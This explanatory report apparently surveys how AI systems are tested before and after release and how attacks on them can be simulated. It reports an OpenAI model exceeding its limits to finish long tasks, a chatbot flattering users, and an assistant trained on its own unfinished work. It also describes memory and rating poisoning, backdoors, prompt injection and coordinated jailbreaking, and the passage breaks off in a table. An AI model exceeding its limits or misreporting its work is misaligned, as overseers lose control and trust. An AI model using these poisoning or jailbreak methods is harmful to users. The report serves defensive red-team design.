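OpenAI saw by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised an alpha phase for some future updates, in which volunteers would try the new version and give direct feedback before launch.

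Written comments should be more useful than ratings, because a tester can explain that the chatbot praised a terrible business plan. But people who volunteer to test a chatbot probably like it more than most people do, and they may enjoy flattery as much as other users do. OpenAI's other main promise, to block a launch over qualitative concerns even when the A/B test looks good, is probably worth more, because in April its own experts had warned it but no rule required it to act.

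### A thousand browsers

Anthropic began its 2025 pilot of Claude for Chrome with 1,000 testers. At the time, hidden instructions still fooled the assistant in 11.2% of the company's own tests. Willison called this "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that any such product was a good idea without completely reliable protection. In separate tests of four browser-specific types of attack, Anthropic had reduced the attacks' success rate from 35.7% to zero.

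The pilot was supposed to add evidence about real attacks, so n in the rule of three is the number of attacks the testers encountered, which may be far smaller than the number of pages they visited. If they encountered 30 attacks and Claude resisted them all, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 10%, only slightly below the laboratory figure at the start of the pilot. To show that at most 1.4% of attacks succeed, the rate Anthropic reported when it opened the extension to all Max subscribers, the pilot would need more than 200 attacks without a success.

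Anthropic also advised testers to start with sites they trusted and to avoid financial, legal and medical ones, and it blocked some risky categories. These precautions must have reduced the number of attacks the pilot could reveal.

The real-world evidence was probably still somewhat useful. When Anthropic opened the extension to all paying customers in 2026, it said in *Claude in Chrome is generally available* that it trained Claude on a growing library of attacks from automated attackers, outside red-teamers and the monitoring of real use. It did not say how many came from each source.

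The same announcement shows how much a success rate depends on the attacks in the test. Three newer models resisted every attack in an evaluation from the pilot, so Anthropic replaced it with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. Claude Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025 failed 16.7% of the time against these attacks. Roughly the same combination had failed 1.4% of the time in the test Anthropic cited when it widened access that month.

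With the newest safeguards, none of the stronger attacks succeeded against three of the current models, and 0.3% succeeded against a fourth, Fable 5. This is great progress, but professional attackers will presumably find better attacks again. Testing the model's resistance to hidden instructions also doesn't test the software around the model. The Hacker News (2026) reported that in March 2026, months after the pilot began, outside researchers disclosed a security flaw in the extension itself.

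### A long-running model inside OpenAI

A small trial inside OpenAI caught an important problem in 2026. The company gave some of its staff access to a model that could work on a difficult problem for very long periods without help. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, reported that the model sometimes exceeded the limits placed on it to finish a task, which the company's existing evaluations had not revealed.

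Those evaluations suited models that worked for shorter periods. When earlier models hit an obstacle, they usually stopped and went back to the user. This model often kept trying, so each task gave it many more opportunities to do something unwanted. A small trial can reveal a fault like this. If it occurs in one long task in a hundred, 300 independent tasks have a 95% chance of revealing it.

OpenAI paused access to the model. Staff turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks, which it had done poorly. They also made the model's actions easier for users to see.

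The most important change was to monitoring. Many safety controls judge one action at a time, but a series of acceptable actions can have an unacceptable result. For example, an office assistant might copy a confidential file into a shared folder on Monday and open the folder to visitors on Wednesday. Either step could be routine, but together they let visitors see the file. OpenAI's new monitor reviews the whole series and can pause the work until the user has looked at it.

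OpenAI tested the new safeguards by putting the model back into a small set of situations where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards and was adjusting the monitor to interrupt legitimate work less often.

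Each step depended on the trial being small and closely watched. OpenAI could pause the model without taking a product away from paying customers, and it had detailed records to build the new tests from. Later in the year, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced a larger pause, which stopped some of the company's training for two weeks.

But OpenAI did not publish how many tasks the model completed before or after the pause. If staff ran 300 tasks in those several weeks without a serious incident, the true rate of serious incidents could still be one in a hundred. The replay also used situations that OpenAI already knew about, so its results may be better than they would be in new situations.

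The Substack commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing and for reporting the episode openly, but argued that the company had mostly learned to catch the misbehaviour instead of removing its cause. On this view, a developer that keeps fixing symptoms will eventually have a more capable model with the same underlying problem. Mowshowitz also doubted that the model exceeded its limits because it forgot its instructions.

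OpenAI could test that doubt fairly easily by repeating the relevant instruction just before the model reaches an obstacle, in tasks unlike those where it had misbehaved. If the model still exceeds its limits as often as before, forgetting is not the explanation, and better memory won't fix the problem. OpenAI does not mention such an experiment in its account.

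## What colluding users can do to a system that learns from them

OpenAI's long-running model changed only when the company's staff retrained it. Some systems also learn from what their users type or click, so users who coordinate their input may be able to change the answers everyone else gets. How easily they can do this depends mostly on how their input enters the system and how many honest users have given input on the same subject.

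### From one user's message to everyone's answers

Stored memory is usually the fastest way for users to change how a system behaves. When a user tells an assistant something, the software may save a note. It later retrieves the notes most similar to a new request and gives them to the model with the request. This changes the model's answer without changing its parameters. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) tested two AI agents and found that a malicious instruction saved in one session affected later sessions without further work by the attacker. One agent was much more vulnerable, partly because it loaded its saved memory automatically at the start of every session, while the other had to search for it.

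When several users share a memory, a false entry can reach all of them, as the one about fines did in the library example. *SMSR* (2026) cites an earlier attack that planted entries in shared memory about 98% of the time. Several entries that look harmless separately may also combine into a harmful memory. *Is it my preference?* (2026) describes an attack that combines such fragments from social media. A librarian who read the entries one at a time would probably approve them all.

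Ratings take longer to have an effect because they don't change the chatbot until the next round of training. When a user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the service stores the click with the question and the reply. The developer later uses many of these records to train a *reward model*, which predicts how people would rate a reply, and then trains the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Some methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot on the ratings directly. With either method, a dishonest rating can affect every user once the chatbot has been trained on it.

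A developer can also train the chatbot on the conversations themselves, so that it learns to write as its users do, which is what many people believe happened to Tay. In August 2022, Meta put a chatbot with a long-term memory on a public website (*BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which gave it the data to try this. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023), Meta's researchers trained a smaller version on everything users had typed, and the share of its replies that a reward model rated good fell from about 83% to 79%. When they trained it on the chatbot's own replies instead, the share rose slightly, to 84%.

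| Route | When a bad input takes effect | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Private memory | Later in the conversation, or in the next one | The owner of the memory |
| Shared memory | As soon as the software saves it | Everyone who shares the memory |
| Updates during a conversation | At the next message | That user, if the developer then discards the update |
| Ratings | After the next round of training | Everyone |
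| Conversations used as training data | After the next round of training | Everyone |

Updating a model during a conversation is still mostly experimental. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, studied a method that adjusts a small add-on to the model after each message. They sent four open models 100 series of twelve increasingly harmful requests. On average, the models complied with the last request 13 percentage points more often with learning on than when they received the same messages with learning off. For Llama-3.1-8B, compliance rose from 15% to 31%.

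This attack is a new kind of jailbreak. It doesn't poison the chatbot for other users, because the service discards the add-on when the conversation ends. A developer that merged the add-ons into the shared model to preserve what they had learned would remove that protection.

### Fifty accounts and a car seat

Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 honest ratings a day, of which 100 concern one brand of child car seat. The people behind 50 colluding accounts want the chatbot to repeat a false story that the seat catches fire, so they send 20 ratings a day on that subject from each account. Their 1,000 ratings make up only 9% of the new daily total of 11,000, but 91% of the 1,100 about the car seat. A developer that tracked only the total would see a 10% rise, and would have to count ratings by subject to see that those about the car seat had increased elevenfold.

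Now suppose users rate answers from 1 to 10. Of the 100 honest users who see the false story, 20 give it a 1, 60 give it a 2 and 20 give it a 3. The colluders always give it a 10.

| Colluding accounts | Ratings from each | Colluders' share of the subject | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 50 | 20 | 91% | 9.3 | 10 |
| 50 | 1 | 33% | 4.7 | 2 |
| 101 | 1 | Just over 50% | 6.0 | 10 |

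If the developer accepts only one rating per account, the fifty colluders supply a third of the ratings on the subject. The mean still more than doubles, because each rating of 10 raises it. The median, which is the middle rating when all are sorted in order, stays at 2. But once the colluders outnumber the honest raters, they decide the median too.

A reward model trained in the usual way on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks learns to predict roughly what share of people would click thumbs-up. That share is an average, even though developers don't normally calculate one for each subject. The reward model also applies what it learns about one subject to similar ones. This could weaken the attack, if honest ratings of other car seats outweigh the colluding users' ratings, or it could spread the false story to other brands.

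The colluders mainly have to overcome the 100 honest ratings about the car seat, because the other 9,900 do little to offset theirs. A sensible group would therefore pick a subject that almost nobody else rates.

### Poison that honest users never contradict

Researchers have mostly tested an extreme case, in which honest data contain nothing on the attackers' subject. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr studied how to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a user's message contains a secret phrase. They poisoned the human preferences used to train a reward model, aiming to make a chatbot comply with harmful requests whenever it saw the phrase. According to *SAFER* (2025), later researchers planted backdoors by poisoning as little as 0.5% of the preference data when the chatbot was trained directly on that data.

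Those attackers could tamper with the training data, which an ordinary user can't do. *LLM Hypnosis* tested attackers who could only write prompts and rate the replies. The attacker prompted the model so that it sometimes stated a falsehood, and gave it a good rating when it did. The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them poisoned, then asked it to choose between a true and a false statement about an imaginary animal. It chose the false one 5% of the time before the attack and 51% or 65% of the time afterwards, depending on how the attacker had worded the prompts.

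Guessing would produce 50%, so the weaker version of the attack made the model choose the falsehood about as often as the truth, and only the stronger version made it choose the falsehood more often. In another test, the researchers mixed 100 poisoned ratings about false financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones. The model chose the false news 73% of the time, up from 34%. The attackers had supplied only 1% of all the ratings, but the ordinary ones came from a general collection and probably included few or none about the false stories, so the attackers may have supplied nearly all the ratings on that subject.

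The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With the usual 200 poisoned ratings, it reverted to what it had learned earlier about the animal and the financial news. Even when the attackers supplied 5,000 of 10,000 ratings, falsehoods appeared in only 16% of such answers. Insecure code was easier to plant and appeared in 60% of the model's solutions after 200 poisoned ratings. A different training method, which uses pairs of replies, reduced the effect to about 11% in the two-choice test and 5% in open answers. This looks considerably smaller than the main result, though *LLM Hypnosis* calls the two comparable.

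These results show that ratings can change what a model treats as fact as well as its tone. They are weak evidence about today's leading chatbots, which are far larger and whose developers may filter the ratings before training on them.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a larger training set did not make a model harder to poison. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever it saw a secret phrase. A hundred documents failed, but 250 worked at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training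 text, and a group of fifty people could write them in an afternoon, at five each.

The same pattern held in the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attackers needed.

The likely explanation is that clean documents never mention the secret phrase, so they don't correct what the model learns about it. False ratings about a car seat are different, because honest parents rate the same answers and disagree. Having more users protects a system against that kind of attack, provided they rate answers on that subject.

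Producing gibberish is a fairly harmless fault. Souly and colleagues did not test whether such a backdoor would survive the safety training that companies carry out before release. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a different backdoor they planted, which made a model switch from English to German. A few hundred documents are enough to put a simple backdoor into a model during training, but it is unknown whether the backdoor would still be there when the public used the model.

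Colluders may not need accounts on the service, because developers collect much of their training text from public websites. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines how coordinated posting on such sites could influence a model. Limits on ratings or accounts don't prevent this, so the developer has to filter the text it collects.

### Making each account cost more

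The simplest defence against false ratings is to limit how many each account can submit. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, worked out how such limits raise an attacker's costs. Apart from a one-off cost of preparation, the attacker pays

⌈N/m⌉ × a + N × r

where N is the number of ratings the attacker needs, m is the most that one account may submit, a is the price of an account and r is the cost of submitting one rating. The brackets mean rounding up. Suppose the car-seat group needs 1,000 ratings, accounts cost $2 each and a rating costs a cent. With a limit of 20 ratings per account, it needs 50 accounts and pays $110. With a limit of one, it needs 1,000 accounts and pays $2,010.

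Limits on each account's ratings can also turn an attack by one person into one that requires a group. *LLM Hypnosis* describes a single user submitting hundreds of ratings. If each account could rate a subject only once, that user would have to recruit hundreds of other people or create hundreds of fake accounts.

Huang and colleagues studied Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by having people compare replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site doesn't train a chatbot, but it combines strangers' opinions in much the same way as a system that does. Using records of about 1.7 million real votes, the researchers simulated an attacker who could usually recognise a chosen model's replies. The attacker needed about 700 dishonest votes to move the second-placed model into first place, and about 3,100 to move the fifth-placed model there. *Dropping Just a Handful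 of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) cites another study that put the number at a few hundred.

The attacker would need about 45,000 comparisons to cast the 700 votes, because the chosen model appears in only some of them. A limit on comparisons is therefore a better defence than a limit on votes, since an honest visitor might make only a few dozen comparisons.

Huang and colleagues estimated that the attack would cost about $440 if Chatbot Arena had no defences, nearly all of it for preparation. The site already had some protections, and its operators knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking. The researchers worked with the operators on further protections, including a login.

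Limits fail against anyone who can get enough accounts. Alibaba's campaign to copy Claude used thousands, so $2,010 would not deter a large company. Requiring a phone number makes accounts more expensive, but as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, an attacker with enough money could hire real people to vote, and identity checks would not catch them. A strict limit also discards honest work. Huang and colleagues suggested that a site might set its limit at the median user's activity, but that would restrict the most active half of its users.

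A developer can combine the limit with a median or another average that resists extreme values. In the car-seat example, this raises the number of accounts the group needs from about 50 to 101. But the median also hides the ratings of honest minorities. Suppose 30 of 100 users give some medical advice a 1 because it is dangerous for people with their illness, and the other 70 give it a 9. The median is 9, which shows no sign of the danger. The mean is 6.6, which might prompt someone to investigate.

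### Deciding whom to trust

A developer can give more weight to users whose past ratings look reliable. Meta's researchers tested several versions of this in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022). They trained a program to recognise offensive messages, using 200 messages that about twenty simulated users had labelled safe or unsafe. In most tests, half the users were trolls. The ordinary trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

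To find the trolls, the researchers trained a model on part of the data, had it predict the labels for the rest, and compared its predictions with the users' labels. They could then remove individual labels that disagreed with the predictions, or everything from users who disagreed too often. The most successful method removed everything from the worst users and only the suspicious labels from everyone else. The table gives the trained program's error rate on a separate set of correctly labelled messages.

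| What the researchers removed | Helpful users only | Half ordinary trolls | Half "gaslight" trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Every wrong label, using the true answers | 4% | 8% | 5% |

The combined method removed most of the damage done by ordinary trolls. The "gaslight" trolls submitted only subtly offensive messages and labelled all of them safe. None of the methods did better against them than removing nothing, and most did worse. Ju and colleagues thought this was partly because the data lacked correctly labelled messages of that kind. The model meant to identify the trolls had learned from their false labels. Colluders would have the same advantage if they chose a subject that no honest user had rated.

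Filtering helped less with real users. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on 94,428 ratings from BlenderBot 3's public website. It agreed with paid reviewers 80.7% of the time, and removing unreliable users raised this to 82.0%. A model trained instead on 22,928 judgements by paid workers agreed 88.8% of the time. The comparison favours the paid workers, because other paid workers supplied the correct answers for the test. Still, a developer with a limited budget would probably gain more from buying a few thousand careful judgements than from perfecting its filter.

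Filtering is hard partly because honest people disagree so much. When users marked BlenderBot 3 replies as inappropriate, paid reviewers considered 46% of those replies good. A filter that removes everyone with unusual opinions will remove many people who are simply stricter than average.

Attackers can also earn trust before they abuse it. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), which proposes a trust system for memory shared between AI agents, describes an agent that behaves normally for a long time before it starts adding false memories. The paper calls this the hardest attack to detect. Attackers who bought old accounts with good records would not have to wait.

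Trust weights also conflict with strict limits on ratings. If each account may submit only one rating, the developer has almost no record by which to judge the account. It is better to let each account submit many ratings but only one per subject, which gives the developer a history to examine without letting any one account dominate a subject.

### Waiting, and going back

A developer that trains on ratings once a week has a week to look for sudden increases and for accounts that behave alike. The delay also forces the attackers to choose between hiding and having a large effect. If the car-seat group spreads its 1,000 ratings over a hundred days, nobody will notice the ten it adds each day to the 100 from honest users. But honest users will submit 10,000 ratings on the subject in that time. If the developer trains on all hundred days together, the group's share falls from 91% to 9%, and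 the mean rises only from 2.0 to about 2.7.

This protection depends on honest users continuing to rate the subject. Attackers planting a secret phrase lose nothing by going slowly, because nobody else uses the phrase.

Time to inspect the data also helps only if the developer looks for the right thing. Feng and colleagues found that an existing program for screening messages flagged all of their attack series before the last request. A second detector, which checked for unusual changes in how well the model predicted text, missed every successful attack on the model they tested it on. The screening worked because the messages became openly harmful. A favourable rating for a false story about a car seat contains nothing offensive, so such a program would be unlikely to flag it, and the developer would have to compare accounts instead.

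A developer that rolls back a poisoned model must also delete the false ratings, since the next round of training would otherwise reintroduce the fault. Similarly, deleting a false note from an assistant's memory is not enough if the assistant has already written other notes based on it. *MemSecBench* (2026) tests this by following a malicious memory from when an agent saves it, through the harm it causes in a later session, to the attempt to remove it.

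Rollback also requires someone to notice the fault. A car-seat manufacturer will complain about a false story, but a backdoored model behaves normally until someone uses the secret phrase, which ordinary tests don't include.

### What honest testers would and wouldn't reveal

A closed beta is good at finding faults in a learning system that appear even when every user is honest. For example, two testers are enough to discover that one person's notes are appearing in another person's answers. *PerMIT* (2026) notes that shared memory can contaminate users' answers without an attacker.

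Honest users can also teach a system the wrong thing, as they did when they rewarded GPT-4o's flattery. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested small models that attempted 30 tasks a day for simulated users and trained each night on the attempts that appeared to have gone well. In one version, a separate model judged this from the users' reactions. It counted polite remarks after a failure as approval, so the assistant trained on its own failures. Three of five runs collapsed after the first night.

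A beta test with polite customers would have exposed this problem by the second morning. Kongsilp's improved version, which ignored reactions that gave no clear verdict, would have been harder to judge. Four of its five runs stayed close to the best achievable performance for two weeks, so a developer that ended its beta at that point would have approved the system. Those four runs then declined slowly, and by day 60 they were no better than models that had judged their own work.

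Testers also can't correct errors they don't see. In another of Kongsilp's experiments, simulated customers asked for changes to their records but saw only the conversation, so they often thanked the assistant for work it hadn't done. These failures made up 80% of what the assistant learned from. Human testers who saw only the conversation would make the same mistake, and the developer would find it only by checking the records.

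A small trial can even make the car-seat weakness easier to see. With a hundredth of its users, the service would receive 100 ratings a day, only one of them about the car seat. One mistaken parent could then determine what the chatbot learned about it. Even without an attack, staff who checked the ratings by subject would realise how little evidence some answers rested on.

Honest testers can't reveal how many colluding accounts it takes to change an answer, or whether staff would notice that the accounts were connected. Adding some rude testers wouldn't help much. About 30% of the people who talked to BlenderBot 3 on its public website were abusive or tried to provoke it, yet Xu and colleagues concluded that much of their feedback was genuine. Paid reviewers agreed with 81% of the thumbs-up ratings from these hostile conversations, compared with 92% of those from ordinary ones. Many people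 who insult a chatbot evidently still rate it honestly, so a trial full of insults may contain very little deliberately false feedback.

A closed beta can also make a good defence look useless. In Ju and colleagues' experiment, removing suspicious users and labels cut the error rate from 31% to 12% when half the users were ordinary trolls, but raised it from 4% to 5% when everyone was helpful. A developer that tested this filter only on honest volunteers would see it discard good data for no benefit, and might switch it off before public release.

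## How a red team can reproduce coordination

Since honest volunteers won't collude, a developer that wants to test for collusion has to supply the colluders itself.

### Setting up the exercise

Security teams agree on written rules with an organisation before they attack it. Sinha and colleagues say these *rules of engagement* set out what the team may attack, which attackers it will imitate, and who will report the faults it finds. The organisation also promises not to sue testers who act in good faith. For a coordinated attack, the rules should also state the attackers' aim, number and budget.

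To test the chatbot that learns from ratings, the company could give twenty testers two weeks, $2,000 and ten accounts each. Their goal would be to make the chatbot tell ordinary parents that a safe car seat catches fire, and they would succeed if it did so in at least five of a hundred fresh conversations. If the goal were vaguer, such as causing trouble, the company could decide afterwards what counted as success.

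The accounts should look as if they belong to 200 different people. If the company creates them all on one morning from one office, its staff will spot them too easily. The testers also need a private channel, such as a group chat, where they can post what works. The organisers should keep the channel's log so they can see when each trick reached each tester.

The defending team should see only what it would see in normal operation, such as automatic alerts, account records and complaints. It shouldn't know who the testers are or when they will start. If the exercise uses a private copy of the chatbot, the company can replay honest users' past ratings, so staff have to pick out the 200 accounts from thousands.

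In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to break a version of Claude guarded by *classifiers*, separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. The demo did not test how Anthropic's staff would respond to an attack. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains that the company did not change the classifiers during the demo, although in real service it could have investigated suspicious users and updated its defences. The demo was a demanding test of the classifiers themselves, partly because an automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough to count, which a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions.

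Anthropic's test also shows why organisers should decide in advance when to stop. The test was planned to last seven days. Nobody got answers to all eight forbidden questions in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. If Anthropic had stopped on the fifth day, it would have reported that nobody had succeeded.

*SwarmLeak* (Farajidizaji, Raina and colleagues, 2026) used a different stopping rule in a small coordinated exercise between AI agents. Four attackers planned in a private channel while posing as colleagues in a work chat, where they tried to get another agent to post confidential details such as a patient's name. Each run ended at the first leak, or when the attackers had used 200,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). This keeps the cost down, but it leaves out what happens after a discovery, when sharing matters most. For the car-seat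 exercise, it would be better to continue for several days after the first success and to stop early only if real users are at risk.

### The same number of attackers working alone

If the 20 testers succeed, the company still doesn't know whether they succeeded because they coordinated or because there were 20 of them. It needs a second group of 20, with the same accounts, time and money, whose members work alone. If the company assigns testers to the groups at random, the difference between the groups' results is an estimate of what coordination adds.

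For example, suppose each tester has a 5% chance a day of finding a certain fault. The chance that at least one of the 20 finds it on the first day is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

This is the same whether or not the testers talk to one another. But if the finder tells the others that evening, all 20 can use the fault the next morning.

| End of day | Chance that somebody has found the fault | Average number who can use it, working alone | Average number who can use it, sharing |
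|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 1.0 | 12.8 |
| 2 | 87% | 2.0 | 17.4 |
| 5 | 99% | 4.5 | 19.9 |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 8.0 | 20.0 |

The testers working alone would need about 70 days, on average, before all of them had found the fault. A company that recorded only the first discovery would miss this difference.

Coordination can speed up the search too. Suppose only one of 100 approaches exposes the fault and each tester can try five a day, so each again has a 5% chance of finding it on the first day. Twenty testers who choose at random will cover only about 64 of the approaches that day, because they repeat one another's work. If they divide the list between them, they will cover all 100 and find the fault.

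Comparing just one pair of groups can easily give a misleading result. Even if neither group shares anything, there is a 46% chance that only one finds the fault on the first day. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 45% and 60%, a company would need about 170 runs of each kind. Few companies could pay 20 people to do that, but AI agents make it practical. Farajidizaji and colleagues completed 168 runs of each kind against each of five models.

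However, they compared four attackers with one and gave both sides the same total number of tokens. That comparison suits an attacker like Alibaba, which pays for the whole campaign and can choose how to divide its budget. It is less suitable for a forum whose members attack for fun, because each new member adds free labour. Such a forum should be compared with the same number of people working alone.

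### What to measure

The organisers should record the time to the first failure in both days elapsed and total hours worked, since a group that divides the search may do many hours of work in very little elapsed time.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported both hours of work and the number of serious weaknesses per thousand queries. They counted a weakness as serious if one attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries to Anthropic's older classifiers and two in 226,000 queries to a newer design. Attacks that got answers to all eight questions took an average of 27 hours to find in the older system, while the only one found in the newer system took 100. These results are encouraging, but the numbers are small. At the older system's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four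 serious weaknesses on average, and two or fewer by chance about a fifth of the time.

After the first successful attack, the organisers should measure how quickly other testers can make it work, and on how many other tasks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) collected successful attacks from a public contest and tried them on 19 models. With one attempt per task, the attacks made models break their rules in 20% to 60% of tasks. With ten attempts, the figure was close to 100% for most models. Someone who joins a group of attackers late may therefore need very little skill.

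Anthropic has proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks that takes some of this into account. Two of its four scores cover how easily an attacker could obtain the technique and how much work it takes to use. The score for ease of discovery ranges from zero for a technique that a trusted tester keeps secret to the maximum for a public one. The log of a shared channel would help in scoring the work required, because the red team could see how long the second and tenth testers took to repeat the first tester's success.

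Time to detection should have two parts: how long staff take to notice that something is wrong, and how long they take to connect the accounts. They might remove a false story about a car seat within an hour but need a week to find the people behind it. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* makes a good start by listing testing the company's monitoring among its aims.

Finally, the organisers have to count the honest users who are wrongly blocked, because a company could stop any attack by banning everyone. Anthropic's first classifiers refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the share of ordinary traffic that the classifiers flagged from 0.38% to 0.05%. That is a drop from 3,800 flags per million exchanges to 500, and some of the flagged exchanges will be real attacks.

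Newer models may still inconvenience many more people. Anthropic made the classifiers on Fable 5, released in June 2026, block some harmless requests about computer security so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that the model's safeguards activated in less than 5% of sessions, passing the request to a weaker model. The share of sessions with a false alarm is therefore also below 5%, and may be much lower.

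Those figures describe filters that classify conversations. A defence that links accounts makes different mistakes, because honest people can look coordinated. For example, thirty pupils may ask the same homework question on the same afternoon from one school's network. The replayed traffic should include groups like this so the company can measure how often the defence would wrongly ban them.

### Public contests and paid bounties

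Most published exercises have had many attackers but little coordination. Majumdar and colleagues describe an event at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023 as the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. The security company Gray Swan later hosted two contests on its website. The first, the *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* in March and April 2025, asked people to make AI agents break their rules, for example by revealing another patient's records. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second, which tested agents against prompt injection. To succeed, attackers usually also had to keep the agent's final reply from revealing the attack.

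Anthropic has relied more on bounties, which pay people for the faults they find. The paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one it held before its public demo, and SC Media covered another for Fable 5.

| Exercise | Participants | Effort | What they found | Sharing between participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan and AISI contest, 2025 | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million attempts | Over 62,000 violations, across 22 models | Forbidden |
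| Gray Swan's later contest | 464 | 272,000 attempts | 8,648 successful attacks, across 13 models | Forbidden by the site's general rules |
| Anthropic's first classifier bounty | 183 active | About 4,700 hours | No universal jailbreak | Not reported |
| Anthropic's public demo, 2025 | 339 who passed at least one question | About 3,700 hours | One universal jailbreak and one borderline case | One winning team of two |
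| Anthropic's Fable 5 bounty, 2026 | Not reported | About 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two narrower ones | Not reported |

The 2025 contest allowed one account per person, banned automated tools, and required participants to keep successful attacks private until 30 days after the end. These rules make a contest fair, but they remove almost everything that distinguishes a coordinated attack. Prizes can also discourage cooperation. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a contest that awarded $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge. A rival could "steal" the prize by finding a shorter attack, so anyone who shared a good one would have been helping a competitor take the money.

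Dziemian and colleagues found that successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest. If participants had been teaching one another, the success rate would probably have risen, although new tasks could have hidden the effect. A few skilled people also had a disproportionate influence on the results, so the effective number of attackers was lower than the 464 who took part.

Contests like these supply only the comparison group for a coordinated exercise. Gray Swan could add a coordinated group fairly cheaply by randomly assigning half the participants to teams of ten, giving each team a private channel, and letting its members share their prizes. It could then compare each team's results with the combined results of ten people who worked alone.

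The contests produced useful evidence about how far a shared attack could spread. The American government's AI testing centre, part of NIST, found that attacks which beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. One developer's red team may therefore find attacks that also threaten its competitors' customers, so companies have good reason to share their findings.

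Bounties usually attract fewer people than contests but keep them working longer. For its first classifier bounty, Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, choosing them for their experience, available time and ethical judgement. None of them found a universal jailbreak, even for a reward of up to $15,000. Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, working as a pair, found one in the public demo. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* quotes Asanova on the "high return on investment for collaborative efforts". This may be true, but one pair's success is only an anecdote unless we know how many other pairs failed.

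Anthropic has since raised its top reward to $35,000. Participants in the current programme must sign an agreement not to disclose jailbreaks, the test questions or one another's identities. Secrecy is sensible when the questions concern biological weapons, but makes it hard for participants to act as a group. Anthropic could still test coordination by putting vetted participants in a closed channel under the same agreement.

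Bounty participants can also miss faults because they lack the right tools. In a test of another of Anthropic's classifier systems, participants sent 569,000 queries, but none of their attacks got fully detailed answers to every question. Experts outside the bounty later found universal jailbreaks in the same system, though Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools.

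### Automated search

Automated red-teaming uses one AI system to attack another, and it can try far more attacks than people can. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a data-centre chip, to search for universal jailbreaks before a limited preview in June. That is equivalent to a thousand of these chips running for a month.

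OpenAI didn't say in the announcement how many universal jailbreaks the search found, so we can't compare its results with those of a bounty. It also didn't say whether the attacking programs shared their discoveries. If they did, the search reproduced one advantage of coordination, because each program could build on the others' successes. But a search aimed at the model tests whether staff can connect hundreds of accounts only if the attacks come through hundreds of accounts. OpenAI has account-level monitoring, which it could have tested with the same programs.

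Anthropic tested Fable 5 with an automated attacker that could take up to 400 turns and "rewind" the conversation whenever a safeguard blocked it, much as a second account could repeat the conversation up to that point and then try something else. Anthropic reported that the attacker succeeded in 5.4% of attempts, compared with 56.6% against the older Claude Opus 4.8. It also said that most of the tasks were simple, and that it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more realistic ones.

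Shortly after Fable 5's release, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken it using several AI agents. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that, according to Anthropic, some of the published answers came from another model and the rest contained only publicly available information. Even if Pliny was right, we would need to know how well one agent did with the same effort before attributing the result to coordination.

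### Crowds of AI agents

With simulated attackers, a red team can run that comparison many times. In *SwarmLeak*, one attacker did at least as well as four against every target. The table shows how often the target leaked anything and the average share of its five protected details it leaked.

| Target model | Any leak, one attacker | Any leak, four attackers | Share leaked, one attacker | Share leaked, four attackers |
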